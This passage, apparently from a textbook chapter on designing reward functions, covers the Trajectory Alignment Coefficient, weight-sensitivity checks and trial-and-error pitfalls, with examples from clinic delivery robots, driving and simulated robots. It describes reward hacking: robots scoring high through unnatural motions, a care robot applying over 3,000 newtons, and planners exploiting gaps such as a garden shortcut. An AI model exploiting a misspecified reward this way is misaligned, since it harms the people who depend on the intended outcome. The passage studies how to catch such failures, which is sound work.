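With a longer list, it helps to have a single measure of how well the two orders match. Muslimani and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the objective rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the objective's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the objective reverses every preference.

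The clinic's five outcomes form ten pairs. The formula orders nine of them as the staff do and reverses one, so its score is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. This is high even though the one disagreement leaves patients without medicine, because the score counts every pair equally. For the same reason, a designer could raise the score just by adding easy comparisons. It is safer to read each disagreement and use the score mainly to compare candidate formulas.

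Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a small simulated world. When they could see the coefficient, they chose reward functions that worked well 41 per cent more often, and 82 per cent preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone. The study was small and tested choosing a reward function, which is easier than writing one.

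Calculating the score doesn't require training a planner, so a designer can discard poor candidates with little computation. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) does this for a racing game. A language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains drivers only on those that agree best with the preferences it has collected. The filter has no effect in the first round, because the system has no preferences until it has compared some drivers.

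### Looking at the best plans

A planner searches through far more outcomes than anyone can list, so the designer should look at the plans it scores highest and add them to the list for people to rank.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises it based on the results. Two of the researchers inspected the robots' behavior by watching videos and rating whether each robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally.

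In tests of walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's reward function, but raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether odd training was the cause, the researchers wrote simple programs that made the robot hop along facing backwards or rock in place. These programs scored about as well, so the problem was in the reward function.

Force and speed are hard to judge from a video, so the designer should show measurements of them alongside it. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. No viewer could have told this from the video. The raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score when a robot arm handled objects (0.78), but only weakly for care robots (0.36)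 and humanoids (0.26). There were only two raters, so these correlations are rough.

When a plan looks wrong, the designer needs to know whether the problem is in the objective or the planner. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring the plan again with the bad behaviour removed and as little else changed as possible. If the original scores higher, the objective encourages the behaviour. The route through the vegetable garden scores 0.05 better than the road around it, so the problem there is in the objective. If the corrected plan scores higher, the planner failed to find a better plan, and changing the weights would be a mistake.

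The designer's choice of test situations also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving situations likely to expose a bad reward. In tests with simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. In one case, the automated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a failure that a designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

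### Varying the weights

Most weights are estimates, so the designer should check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the choice of plan. Plan B brings the linen late, at 12:30, and uses 20 litres of fuel, while Plan D brings everything on time and uses 90 litres. If the penalty is $w$ for late linen and $f$ for each litre of fuel, the totals are $w + 20f$ for B and $90f$ for D, so B is better when $w$ is less than $70f$.

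With the current weights of 5 and 0.1, B wins. Suppose the staff think that $w$ could be anywhere from 4 to 6 and $f$ anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12. Changing either weight alone within its range never changes the choice, but changing both can:

| Late linen | Litre of fuel | Plan B | Plan D | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 5.6 | 7.2 | B |
| 4 | 0.12 | 6.4 | 10.8 | B |
| 6 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 7.2 | D |
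| 6 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 10.8 | B |

These four combinations are enough because each penalty is a weighted sum, so a plan that beats another at all four extremes also beats it everywhere in between. In the one case where D wins, B's penalty is only 0.4 higher, equal to the penalty for using five litres of fuel, so the designer can reasonably leave the weights alone.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that produces a range of weights instead of a single set. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic, for instance, matters because it saves time. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip duration, and asks people to compare pairs of outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the questions are chosen to cut the remaining range roughly in half.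 The designer can stop asking if the same plan is best for all the remaining weights.

The procedure only asks questions to which either answer is still possible given the earlier answers, so the answers never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a person's mistake goes unnoticed and may rule out the right weights for good. Repeating a few questions in different words would be a sensible precaution. The paper sets out the method and its mathematics, but doesn't test it on people.

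The task's settings are worth checking in the same way as the weights, because a change that seems unrelated to safety can make the car more reckless. At the intersection, a parked car scores −1 because it loses 0.01 every fifth of a second until the 20-second time limit. With the 60-second limit used in a harder version of the task, it would score −3 and, if nothing else changed, the objective would accept a crash every 0.05 km instead of every 0.11 km.

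### What the tests miss

An objective can rank every listed outcome correctly and still misrank one that nobody listed. Suppose a car's reward is the share of the route it covers. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn the same average reward for progress, but the researchers say they would much rather have the service that sometimes cancels. Comparing a crash, a parked car and a successful trip would not reveal this problem, because none of those outcomes leaves an unharmed passenger at the roadside.

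A very long list doesn't guarantee coverage either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores learned reward functions on 500 trajectories, far more than most people would be willing to rank. But those trajectories come from training a policy with the correct reward, so a planner following a faulty reward may reach states that none of them visit.

Attributes missing from both the objective and the test are harder to detect. If the staff's list of outcomes mentions only medicine, linen and fuel, the route through the garden looks like an ordinary trip that saves half a litre of fuel. The staff will prefer it, the objective will rank it higher too, and the coefficient will be 1. The designer can reduce this risk by showing people a map or video of the whole trip and asking what else they would want to know before choosing. It also helps to ask people outside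 the clinic, such as the neighbour, who would mention the vegetables. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among those with a stake in the outcome.

### Revising after a failed test

When the staff's ranking of outcomes differs from the objective's, the designer should first make sure that everyone understood the outcomes the same way. If the staff disagree among themselves, no set of weights will satisfy all of them, so they have to settle the disagreement before the designer can set the weights.

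It may also be unclear what people objected to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is harder to tell which part of a trajectory led to people's choice when they compare whole trajectories than when they compare short segments. A designer can follow up by asking people to compare pairs of outcomes that differ in only one respect.

Changing the weights isn't always enough. In the clinic's formula, late medicine and no medicine break the same three preferences, so no positive penalty for fuel can make late medicine score better than none. The formula needs another condition, which the designer could add by splitting the 80 points for medicine into 30 for missing noon and 50 for missing 1 p.m. Medicine at 12:10 without linen then has a penalty of $30 + 20 + 2 = 52$, well below the 100 for staying at the depot, and the other four outcomes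 keep their old scores. The clinic still has to say whether 30 and 50 are right. In other cases, such as the two doses of medicine, the planner also needs a memory before any reward can express the preference.

Adjusting the weights until a failed case looks right can leave them wrong for other cases. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a simulated creature that should spend as little time hungry as possible. Food and water are in different corners of a small grid, and the creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of the participants' reward functions, 83 per cent worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners.

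One participant's reward function gave 0.5 for every step on which the creature was hungry but not thirsty. It was still worth going to eat when the food was nearby, but when the food was far away, the best policy was to stay by the water and go hungry. The participant had rewarded being hungry but not thirsty as if it were worth having for its own sake, when it is only a stage on the way to a meal.

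Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A good result in a single run may therefore depend more on the layout or the algorithm than on the reward function.

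Trial and error is still the usual method. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had used it for their latest reward function. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it. The method is appropriate when watching a planner teaches the designer something about the task, such as that late medicine is still worth having. The ranking should then change to reflect it. If the planner is merely slow to learn, the designer should change the training, not the ranking.

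After each change, the designer should rerun every earlier comparison, because correcting one pair can put another in the wrong order. The designer should also set aside some comparisons only for a final check. If the revised objective does well on the comparisons that guided the changes but badly on the ones set aside, the designer has only fitted the weights to the first set.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that the designer write a separate reward function for each situation instead of tuning one for every situation at once. A program then combines these functions into an estimate of what the designer wants overall.

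This builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the planner considers the objectives that could have led the designer to write that reward, and chooses a cautious plan. A robot whose ranking had been tested only on roads would then be cautious about entering a vegetable garden, provided it could tell a garden from a road.
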